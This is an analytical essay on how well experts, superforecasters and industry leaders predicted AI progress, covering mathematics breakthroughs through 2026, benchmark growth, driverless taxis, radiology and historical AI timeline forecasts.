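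The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, began in June 2025. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe a panel of 339 experts who answer new questions every month. The experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at the leading AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions, so the groups can be compared.

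### Olympiad gold in July 2025

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. In July 2025, AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard. In 2022, the superforecasters had given this a probability of 2.3%, and the domain experts 8.6%.

By then the tournament's organisers knew the outcomes of 38 questions, including three about the benchmarks MATH (problems from school mathematics competitions), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened.

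| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

For Olympiad gold, the superforecasters' Brier score is 0.95 and the experts' is 0.84, so the experts were only slightly less wrong. The combination of all four outcomes would be a 1-in-32,000 event by the superforecasters' figures and a 1-in-500 event by the experts', but only if the outcomes were independent. They aren't, because anyone who underestimated how fast language models would improve in general was bound to get all four wrong. The table is therefore better evidence of one large mistake than of four separate ones.

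The experts may have forecast AI more accurately than the superforecasters without knowing more about it. Specialists may tend to be hopeful about their own field, which makes their forecasts more accurate when the field does well. On climate technology, the experts also expected more progress than the superforecasters did, but they were further from the truth. They predicted that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all the questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate.

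### A Millennium Prize problem by 2054

Olympiad problems have known solutions, but the seven Millennium Prize problems had none when the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each in 2000. Mathematicians had solved one of them by 2025.

AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would be able to solve a long-standing open problem such as one of these. In the 2023 round, the answer was 27 years, or about 2050, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. In the December 2024 round, it was about 2054, according to Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared many groups' forecasts with the outcomes.

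Todd calls 2054 the median estimate, but it isn't the same as the middle person's answer, though it serves the same purpose. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes how the 2023 survey produced its dates. About 250 people were asked about each task, and each gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and reported the year in which the average reached 50%.

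The dates also depend heavily on how the question is put. In 2023, half of the respondents named the years by which an event would reach fixed probabilities, and the other half gave probabilities for fixed years. Asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, the first group answered 17 years and the second 34. When AI Impacts asked about all occupations instead of all tasks, the combined date moved from 2047 to 2116, although the two questions mean nearly the same thing. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns of these framing effects and also suggests that optimists about AI may be overrepresented in such surveys. Neither flaw explains the error about mathematics, because halving the wait would still put the date around 2040, and a surplus of optimists should have made it too early.

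LEAP's experts were more hopeful in 2025. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. This wording is looser than the survey's because it also covers a human mathematician who solves the problem with substantial AI help. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%. AIgazine's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030* gives a figure of 20% for 2030. Spreading that 20% evenly over the years gives about 4% for the first year.

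Todd put the chance of a solution by December 2027 at 7%, an estimate he now calls "woefully off". He writes that one of the few people to predict the coming run of results was Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, in July 2025. Gary Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy". Marcus gave no probability, so his claim can't be given a Brier score, but it was a bad description of something that happened within about fifteen months.

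### What AI proved in 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI's models solved the Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t}+(u\cdot\nabla)u=-\nabla p+\nu\,\Delta u+f,\qquad \nabla\cdot u=0.$$

Here $u$ is the fluid's velocity at each point, $p$ its pressure, $\nu$ its viscosity, and $f$ any outside force. The problem is whether a flow that starts smooth must stay smooth forever. The models proved that it need not, because the speed becomes infinite in finite time under a certain smooth outside force, which the prize's official wording allows. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released a stronger, heavily AI-assisted proof that needs no outside force.

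According to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026), Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge, and OpenAI denies it. The dispute matters very little to the forecasts, because LEAP's question counted substantial assistance from AI and both sides used AI.

AI reached this milestone even earlier by the survey's definition. AI Impacts told respondents to call a task feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories "could implement it in less than a year if they chose to". OpenAI had a solution in September 2026, so the task was feasible by about September 2025, nine months after researchers had predicted it was three decades away.

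On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems from most areas of mathematics. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reviewed the release four days later in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI listed 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. It supplied complete proofs for 42% of the problems in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Three of the proofs had already been withdrawn and fourteen had needed repairs, which Leech et al. consider normal for research at this level. They put the cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 a problem.

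One result was a weak form of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeta function. For a complex number $s$ with real part above 1,

$$\zeta(s)=1+\frac{1}{2^s}+\frac{1}{3^s}+\frac{1}{4^s}+\cdots,$$

and there is a standard way to extend the function to other values of $s$. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, every $s$ at which the function is zero has a real part between 0 and 1. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that the real part is always exactly ½. If so, the prime numbers are spread out very evenly. The usual formula for how many primes there are below 10^20, for instance, must be right to within one part in 100 million. The weak form, called quasi-Riemann, says only that the real parts stay some fixed distance below 1.

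Even that was more than specialists had expected. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), which collected mathematicians' responses in the days after the release, Tim Santens wrote that he had thought quasi-Riemann was "complete science fiction". About six weeks later, on 20 November, Alpöge, working with Claude models inside Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis, written entirely in Lean. The proof is 17 million lines long, probably more Lean than people have ever written, according to Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The next day a group of independent mathematicians announced that several checking programs had confirmed every step.

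*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed, 32 had been solved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The most solved in any earlier year was four. One proof can settle several related problems, so there may have been fewer than 32 separate breakthroughs, but that was equally true of the earlier years.

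Only 21% of the October results were counterexamples, and djbinder found that about a fifth of the AI solutions to the 300 most-discussed problems were too. For solutions by people over the past decade, the share was a quarter. These figures suggest that AI was not mainly solving conjectures that a single counterexample refutes, which suit a machine because it can try a huge number of candidates without any deep idea.

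### Known answers and new ideas

Todd has explained that he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. Robert de Neufville, who writes about forecasting, made a similar assumption in 2025, when he wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, partly because they seemed poor at producing insights near the frontier of knowledge. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) recounts how he withdrew that argument a year later, because models that solve important open problems clearly can produce such insights.

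The assumption was reasonable when they made it. Olympiad setters choose problems with a short solution that a clever teenager could find in a few hours. An open problem may have no short solution, and many able people have already tried the obvious approaches. Before 2026 there was little evidence about whether a model that was good at Olympiad problems would be any good at open ones.

A comment by the mathematician Roman Sauer suggests one reason the gap was small. Sauer's favourite trick is to replace a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. He recognised it in OpenAI's solutions to two of the October problems, which he said "could not be farther apart", and called both solutions deeply creative. Much original mathematics applies a known idea where nobody had thought to use it. A model trained on nearly all of the literature has more known ideas to try than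 any one person, and can keep trying them without tiring.

### P versus NP

The best-known problem still open in early December 2026 is whether P equals NP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. NP is the class in which a computer can *check* a proposed solution in polynomial time. Suppose you have 100 whole numbers and want to know whether some of them add up to exactly a million. You can check any given selection with a pocket calculator, but trying every selection would take about 10^30 attempts. If P equals NP, every problem in NP can be solved by a method fundamentally faster than this kind of search. Nearly all experts believe that P does not equal NP, but nobody has proved it.

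AI has produced results on two problems closely related to P versus NP. In October, models from OpenAI and Anthropic disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, according to AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026). On 23 November, Anthropic released a proof of an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Herbst (2026) writes in *167 Years, Then a Week* that computer scientists had treated that problem as a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s.

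Two prominent complexity theorists drew different conclusions about how close a proof of P ≠ NP is. Scott Aaronson wrote in a blog post of 25 November that he felt "in my bones", for the first time, that a proof was not far away. Lance Fortnow, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (December 2026), agreed that P ≠ NP is probably true but saw no good approach to proving it. He stood by an old prediction: "I won't see a proof in my lifetime by man or machine."

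Fortnow's prediction is easier to refute than Aaronson's. A proof in the next few decades would refute Fortnow's, but Aaronson would first have to say how far "not far" is. The recent record favours Aaronson, because nearly everyone who estimated how long AI would need for hard mathematics estimated too long. But that record mostly covers problems AI has solved. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems before the October release and published results on 372 of them, so the model failed on about nine out of ten. P versus NP could easily remain among the unsolved problems for a long time. The chance of a proof by 2030 is probably well above what experts would have said in 2024, but well below certainty.

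### Why simple rules did so well

The 2022 tournament also compared the forecasters with two simple methods: assuming no change and assuming the current trend would continue. Individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat either method over the 38 questions.

The Institute attributes this to the questions, many of which suited such rules. Some were about unlikely events, such as attacks with particular weapons, which didn't happen. Others were about quantities that change slowly. People who have thought hard about a question tend to find a reason to expect, usually wrongly, that this time will be different.

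Combining people's forecasts helped a good deal. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, though it still didn't beat the trend. To see what averaging can do, let each person's error have variance $\sigma^2$ and let $\rho$ be the correlation between any two people's errors. The average of $n$ forecasts then has an error with variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}\right).$$

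If people's errors are unrelated ($\rho=0$), averaging 169 forecasts cuts the typical error to a thirteenth. If the errors have a correlation of $\rho=0.3$, averaging cuts it only to about 55%, and adding more people hardly helps. Medians behave similarly. Most of the forecasters expected AI to progress more slowly than it did, and no way of combining their answers could have removed that shared error.

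"No change" must have been a very poor forecast for the AI benchmarks, where scores rose even more than people had predicted. Extending the trend was a better rule, but it requires choosing a scale and a starting date, and people made mistakes with both.

### From 2% to 4%

Todd writes that he had not fully appreciated how benchmark scores grow. He now thinks a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings. He had been treating it like a rise from 10% to 12%.

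A score can't keep doubling, since it can't pass 100%. A better scale is the odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one. The odds rise by a factor of 2.04 from 2% to 4% and by 2.25 from 10% to 20%, so the two steps are still nearly equal. Odds are a better scale because most problems in a test are in the middle range of difficulty. A weak model can solve only the few easiest problems. As it improves at a steady rate, it reaches the middle range and its score rises quickly, then flattens when only a few very hard problems remain.

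The table shows scores on an imaginary benchmark where the odds of a correct answer double at every step, alongside a forecast that extends a straight line through the first two scores.

| Steps of equal progress | Score if the odds double each time | Straight-line forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 4% | 4% |
| 3 | 14% | 8% |
| 6 | 57% | 14% |
| 9 | 91% | 20% |

Scores on FrontierMath, a set of problems that might each take a doctoral student several days, followed a similar pattern. The best score was 2% in late 2024, just before OpenAI announced o3, 41% at the end of 2025, and 94% by September 2026. The odds of a correct answer grew about 34-fold in the first period and 23-fold in the shorter second period. Extending the first period's growth in odds would have given a forecast of about 90% for September 2026, though it is easier to pick the right scale in hindsight. In August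 2025, Todd forecast 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. LEAP's median expert expected 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%.

### Time horizons, coding and revenue

The choice of starting date mattered most in forecasts of time horizons. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a software task a model can complete with a given reliability, based on the time a skilled person would need. When LEAP asked its panel on 20 April 2026, the best model could do tasks of an hour and a half with 80% reliability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model.

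The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours implies one doubling every seven months, which was METR's estimate of the long-run trend when it introduced the measure in 2025. Progress since 2024 had been faster, with a doubling about every four months. Continuing that trend from April gives a little over six hours by the end of the year. Todd had predicted six hours, and in October he thought that was on track. He says that in his earlier forecasts he had often split the difference between the slow and fast trends because he couldn't tell whether the fast one would last.

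LEAP's forecasts for a very hard set of programming problems went wrong within days. In a survey that ran until 20 December 2025, the median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% just after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader commented under the article that the set had only fifteen problems, of which the model solved five, so each problem was worth about seven points. Solving three would still have given a score of 20%, above the 14% forecast for 2026.

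Forecasters also underestimated AI revenue, which might seem a sounder measure than test scores because customers have to pay. Most of the other figures below come from Todd's comparison.

| Measure | Who made the forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | LEAP experts | 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Very hard programming problems | LEAP experts | 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% around the end of 2025 |
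| METR time horizon, 80% reliability | LEAP experts | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

### What the forecasters got right

Some forecasts for 2025 were good. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts in another survey with the results. For FrontierMath, the median was 40% and the score was 40.7%. Forecasts for two software tests were about right or fairly close. For OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks, the median was 60% and the score was 72.6%. The one bad miss was Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the median was 20 points too low.

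Part of the explanation may be that these forecasts covered only one year. By the time they were made, o3 had also raised the FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, so a further rise was easy to expect.

The 2016 forecasts from the first round of the AI Impacts survey also held up for a while. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed them after ChatGPT appeared and found that the experts had, on the whole, got the 32 milestones "just right". So experts don't always underestimate AI, though they did in the years when progress sped up.

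Forecasters have also been right, so far, that the economy would change slowly. Todd wrote in 2025 that most of it would "probably continue pretty much as normal for a while". Most other forecasters agreed, and Todd finds that using AI has had no large effects on GDP or employment yet. However, Murphy and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist Jason Furman that the AI boom accounted for roughly half of American growth in the first half of 2025, mostly through spending on equipment and software to build AI.

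AI could prove the Riemann hypothesis and still barely affect GDP. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical implications of any of the October results in mathematics, though he expected some to follow once people understood the ideas. Older forecasts show the same split between AI's abilities and its economic effects. An analysis for Open Philanthropy of an earlier tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus found that people had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated the growth of computing power, the number of publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators.

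### Todd's ranking

Todd's comparison, published in October 2026, covers the previous eighteen months. He ranks superforecasters and the general public last because they underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The heads of AI companies were the only group that mostly erred by being too optimistic, and in his view only slightly. Anyone who expected what they promised within six months to take six to eighteen months would have done well.

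He also gives a high rating to *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over its own development within about two years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the speed it described, a figure they later raised to about 75%. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It put the largest AI company's annualized revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

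The ranking is broadly fair, but the method favours forecasts of fast progress. A 2025 forecast that a score will reach 75% by 2030 is proved too low if the score reaches 94% in 2026, but a forecast of 100% by 2030 can't be proved too high until 2030. In 2026, a list of misses on forecasts for 2030 can therefore contain only forecasts that were too slow. This doesn't affect forecasts for dates that have passed, such as those in the 2022 tournament, which also underestimated progress. It does affect the company leaders, whose boldest predictions are about human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. Their statements were also looser than the panels' numbers, which makes it easier to score them generously. Todd's own forecast that revenue at the leading companies would reach $225 billion by the end of 2026 may turn out too high, as he acknowledges.

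Superforecasters may not remain the group that expects the slowest AI progress, either. They are skilled at changing their minds on new evidence and had evidently done so by the spring of 2026, when they expected slightly faster progress than the experts on several questions. The median forecast for when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public.

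The next large batch of questions from the 2022 tournament comes due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the probability at 1% and the experts at 9%. The Institute found no link between participants' accuracy on the first 38 questions and their views on long-term risks, so those early results are little help in deciding which group to believe about the distant future.

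## Driving, radiology and human-level AI: errors in both directions

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI in mathematics, but on driving they have made large errors in both directions. In 2004 two economists doubted that a computer could manage a left turn across traffic, and in 2016 Ford promised cars with no steering wheel by 2021.

### The left turn

In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), Frank Levy and Richard Murnane tried to explain which tasks computers would take over. They thought computers were best at work that people could reduce to rules, such as approving mortgages, which by then was almost entirely automatic. They put driving at the opposite extreme. A driver turning left against traffic sees oncoming cars, traffic lights, billboards, trees and perhaps a policeman, and has to judge where each one is and whether it is a hazard. Levy and Murnane found it "hard to imagine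 discovering the set of rules" that would reproduce what the driver does (quoted in Frey and Osborne, *The Future of Employment*, 2013).

Levy and Murnane's argument, like Bar-Hillel's about the playpen, assumes that somebody has to write the knowledge down. A longer extract in Memex's *Reflections on the revolution in automobiles* shows that they qualified it, calling the programming enormously difficult "at present" and making an exception for highly structured situations. Frey and Osborne left out both qualifications and described Levy and Murnane as asserting that driving in traffic is "insusceptible to automation".

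Highway driving is fairly structured. According to the Computer History Museum, the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns had already gotten a Mercedes van to drive itself for hundreds of highway miles in the 1980s.

In March 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered a million dollars for the fastest driverless vehicle to cross about 140 miles of the Mojave Desert. The best one travelled a little over seven miles. In October 2005 five vehicles completed a 132-mile course, and Stanford University's entry, Stanley, won in just under seven hours.

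Stanley's lasers could map the ground reliably for only about 20 metres ahead, too short a distance for driving fast. Its software therefore took a patch of ground that the lasers had found to be flat, learned its colours from the camera image, and looked for the same colours further ahead. It repeated this continuously as the ground changed, so nobody had to write a rule for what a desert road looks like.

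DARPA's next contest, in 2007, had oncoming traffic, unlike the one in the desert. Robot cars had to turn left across a stream of cars with human drivers on a closed air base, and six of the robot cars finished the course. Their programs decided when to go largely by hand-written rules. They measured the distance and speed of each oncoming car, and went if the gap was long enough. This was a highly structured situation, so strictly it fell under Levy and Murnane's exception. Public roads fell outside that exception, and American Scientist's *Leave the Driving to It* reported that Google's seven computer-controlled cars had covered 140,000 miles on them, with a human driver who seldom intervened.

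Making the turn reliably on any street took much longer. According to Eponymous Pickle's *Avoiding Left Turns* (2017), Gill Pratt, head of the Toyota Research Institute, said that year that safe left turns would take five to ten years to perfect. He thought the hardest cases were when the car has to predict what other people are thinking. His forecast was good, because within that period driverless taxis were turning left in several American cities, using networks trained on recorded driving to predict what other road users would do.

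### Promises for 2018 to 2021

Google's early results made its cars look more capable than they were. Memex noted that the cars had driven more than half a million miles without causing an accident, about twice as far as the average American drives between crashes. But a person had always been there to take over in difficult moments. Sebastian Thrun, who had led Stanley's team and then Google's, said that without that person a car could go only about 50,000 miles on freeways before making a major mistake. A busy taxi covers roughly that distance in a year, so a fleet of a thousand would make about a thousand major mistakes a year, even if city streets were as easy as freeways.

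In December 2015 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, said that complete autonomy was about two years away. The following October he promised that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 he promised a million robot taxis for 2020. Ford planned a car without a steering wheel for 2021, and Lyft's president, John Zimmer, expected driverless cars to provide most of the company's rides by the same year. None of these predictions came true on time.

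David Mindell wrote in *Jobless Future?* that anyone who believed such forecasts would have expected to be reading or sleeping in the back seat on the way to work by 2018. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Rodney Brooks (2026) reviewed twenty predictions he had collected from industry executives by 2017. Eighteen were for dates up to 2025, and he found that none of those had come true, even late.

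In 2013, Frey and Osborne corrected one prediction about automated driving that was too pessimistic and made another that was too optimistic. They cited Google's cars as evidence against Levy and Murnane's view that driving would be hard to automate, then argued that truck driving "will soon be automated". Thirteen years later, nearly every truck on American roads still has a driver.

### Driverless taxis in 2026

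Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, runs by far the largest driverless service in the United States. At the end of 2025 it operated in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It had promised to add Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando in 2026, and Brooks believed in the summer that it would. In February 2026 the company reported more than 400,000 rides a week. Amazon's Zoox covers smaller areas of Las Vegas and San Francisco. According to Brooks's summer account, Tesla's taxis still had a human safety driver on board or in a following car. In China, Baidu reported about 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in the autumn of 2025.

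These cars do what Levy and Murnane found hard to imagine, but they do less than the executives promised. Waymo sells rides within mapped areas, not cars that will take their owners anywhere, and it had to cut back its freeway service in May 2026 after several safety incidents.

A Waymo can also request help from a remote worker, who can tell it, for example, to ignore a dead traffic light. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars came to more than 7,000 dark signals. They were designed to treat these as four-way stops, but sometimes requested confirmation first. So many requests came in at once that the replies were late and cars blocked junctions. Waymo doesn't publish how often its cars request help in normal conditions. Brooks reports that it is believed to be every few miles.

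Brooks says cars that rely on remote staff do not count as driverless, because the companies had promised cars that needed no people at all. He has a point about costs, since remote staff use up some of the money saved on drivers. But the remote workers give the car instructions and do not steer it. The task in dispute was judging the gap when turning left across traffic, and in a Waymo, software does that.

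### Hinton and the radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won him a Nobel Prize, told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that people should "stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that neural networks would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

Hinton made a forecast about a task, reading medical images, and used it to give advice about an occupation. The forecast was too early but right about the direction of change. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, a program gave each breast X-ray a risk score. One radiologist then read most of the low-scoring images and two read the high-scoring ones, instead of the usual two for every image. Radiologists using the program found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. European regulators have also approved a program that reports on healthy chest X-rays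 without a radiologist. But most approved programs look for only one or a few kinds of problem, and when his five years ran out in 2021, no system could do all of a radiologist's reading.

The advice was much worse than the forecast. American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025. The Mayo Clinic, which uses AI heavily, had more than 400 radiologists that year, 55% more than in 2016.

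One reason is that radiologists do more than interpret images. They also decide which scan a patient needs, carry out procedures, and discuss results with other doctors. A study of hospital radiologists in Vancouver found that interpreting images took about 36% of their time. If AI halved that time, each case would take 82% as much work as before, and a 22% rise in cases would use up the whole saving. Even if AI did all the interpretation, a 56% rise in cases would keep every radiologist as busy as before. Scans have been growing more common for decades, partly because each one has become quicker and easier to do.

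The other 64% of the work protects radiologists' jobs only while it needs a person, and some occupations have no such work left over. Levy and Murnane described both outcomes. Mortgage underwriters had made a good living by applying rules to loan applications, and computers took over nearly all of that work. Secretaries lost much of their typing and became a smaller share of the workforce, but those who remained took on training new staff and doing research on the internet.

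Hinton told The New York Times in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only the analysis of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. That is a fair correction of the forecast, but his advice to stop training radiologists was still wrong. An American who started medical school in 2016 would have finished training as a radiologist in about 2025, so if the schools had followed his advice, hospitals would now be short of those radiologists.

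### Simon's essay and Minsky's denial

Herbert Simon, whose forecast for computer chess came true thirty years late, also wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually date this to 1965, when Simon reprinted it in a book, but Luke Muehlhauser traces it to 1960 in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016). In the passage that follows, which Muehlhauser also quotes, Simon expected people to keep their greatest comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and in services that depend on meeting customers face to face.

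Muehlhauser thinks this makes it less clear that Simon was predicting human-level AI, but that seems too generous to Simon. People can have a comparative advantage even if machines are better at everything, because it lies where the machines' lead is smallest. Simon could consistently have meant that machines would be able to do all work but that employers would still find it cheaper to use people for some of it. On that reading, his technical forecast was wrong, since no machine in 1980 could do most human work.

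His economic forecast in the same essay was excellent. He predicted a shift from factory and clerical jobs to personal service, without mass unemployment. Levy and Murnane wrote that he would have won any prize for predicting the future of work.

The other famous quotation from these years is probably unreliable. In 1970 Life magazine reported that Marvin Minsky, co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in "three to eight years". Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. The journalist, Brad Darrach, was careless at best. He called Turing "Ronald" and claimed that a Stanford robot that could barely get along a straight corridor could explore the moon alone for months.

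In 1967 Minsky wrote that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". This prediction is nearly as bold as the disputed quotation, so the quotation isn't needed as evidence.

Muehlhauser found a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. Of these, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42% expected them to take more than 50 years. So even near the end of the most optimistic period, a timetable like Simon's was a minority view among the people closest to the work.

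Some prominent scientists had objected much earlier. In 1961 Minsky said he would bet that an IBM 704, a 1950s computer, could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, called such predictions "nice bets" but asked, "how long do we have to wait?" Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, thought that tasks such as pattern recognition and translation might need a different type of computer. Muehlhauser suspects that more of the early researchers were sceptical than their publications suggest, because most said nothing about timing and optimists had more reason to write about it. That is plausible, but the fact that researchers didn't write about timing is only weak evidence that they were sceptical.

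### Always twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested the old joke that human-level AI is always about twenty years away. Their collection of 257 AI predictions made since 1950 included 95 with some kind of date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range.

| | Experts | Non-experts |
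|---|---|---|
| Predictions with a date | 62 | 33 |
| Predictions 16 to 25 years ahead | 21 (34%) | 13 (39%) |

If the experts had spread their dates evenly over the next fifty years, about 20% would have fallen in that range, so the dates do cluster there to some extent, but the joke fits only about a third of the predictions. It fits those of the mathematician I. J. Good very well. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain was about 20 years away. In 1962 he named 1978, which was 16 years ahead, and by 1970 he had moved to about 1994, which was 24 years ahead.

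Armstrong and Sotala also tested a more cynical theory, that forecasters predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, in time to save them. They could estimate the forecaster's lifespan for 55 predictions. Only 12 of those predictions gave a date within five years of the expected death, which is evidence against the theory.

Armstrong and Sotala found no sign that expertise helped. Experts often disagreed with each other by fifty years, and their predictions looked much like those of journalists and amateurs, and like the 15 predictions whose dates had already passed. They thought this was to be expected, because people develop good judgment when they quickly learn whether they were right, and nobody forecasting human-level AI had ever had that feedback. They added that if AI needed new insights and not just more work, its date would be as hard to predict as the date of a proof of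 the Riemann hypothesis.

The evidence is good reason to distrust any single date, but it can't show that the more recent predictions were wrong. Two groups can predict the same number of years ahead and differ in accuracy, and in 2012 nobody could score a prediction for 2030. A forecaster who said "twenty years" in 1960 was badly wrong, but the same forecast made in 2010 pointed to 2030, which hasn't arrived yet and looks far more reasonable now than it did then.

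The collection was also a poor sample. When Muehlhauser sorted 65 forecasts from a version of it, about 70% came from three groups: the first AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The collectors found only three forecasts from the years 1971 to 1992. Very few experts seem to have published dates during much of the field's history. They had learned from the failures of the 1960s, and the boom of the early 1980s focused mainly on selling narrow programs that imitated a specialist's decisions.

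### Brooks's scorecard

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a long list of dated forecasts about cars, robots and space travel, and he has scored them every year since, which the early optimists never did. He thought people confuse several speeds, such as the months in which a new idea can spread among researchers and the decades a new machine takes to spread through an economy. The table gives some of the results up to his summer 2026 update, and some of the verdicts are not his.

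| Forecast | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities, no earlier than 2028 | Five cities in 2025, perhaps ten by the end of 2026 | Almost certainly right |
| Electric cars reach 30% of US car sales, no earlier than 2027 | Under 8.5% in 2025 | Right, but far too hopeful |
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning, between 2023 and 2027 | Large language models became that in 2023 | Right about the date, doubtful on the wording |
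| A driverless taxi service in a major US city that goes wherever the passenger asks, no earlier than 2032 | Waymo offered something very close in San Francisco by 2024 | Wrong by about eight years |
| Space tourists make short flights more than once a week, by 2026 | Both companies have paused their flights | Wrong, too hopeful |

Brooks counts the third forecast as a success because of language models, but they are a form of deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. He does not count the fourth as a failure, because Waymo uses remote workers and its cars often won't stop exactly where he wants. For the 50-city forecast, however, he accepted services with remote workers. By that standard, the 2032 forecast has failed, apart from the quibble about where the car stops.

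Brooks's list is biased in his favour. A forecast of "no earlier than 2027" fails only if the event happens before 2027, so it counts as right even if the event never happens. Someone who wrote "no earlier than 2100" beside every item would also have done well. Brooks acknowledges that he was too optimistic overall, and says that his forecast about electric cars was probably wildly so.

In 2018 many people thought Brooks was far too gloomy, but his predictions about cars and robots were much closer than the executives'. He had hoped that by 2025 a laboratory robot could carry a parcel from a van into a house, and he knows of no plausible demonstration yet. Levy and Murnane's example of a simple task that defeated computers was crossing a crowded room to choose an apple from a bowl. Brooks, whose former company has put 55 million cleaning robots in people's homes, still sees no robot that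 can get around a cluttered house with even a single step.

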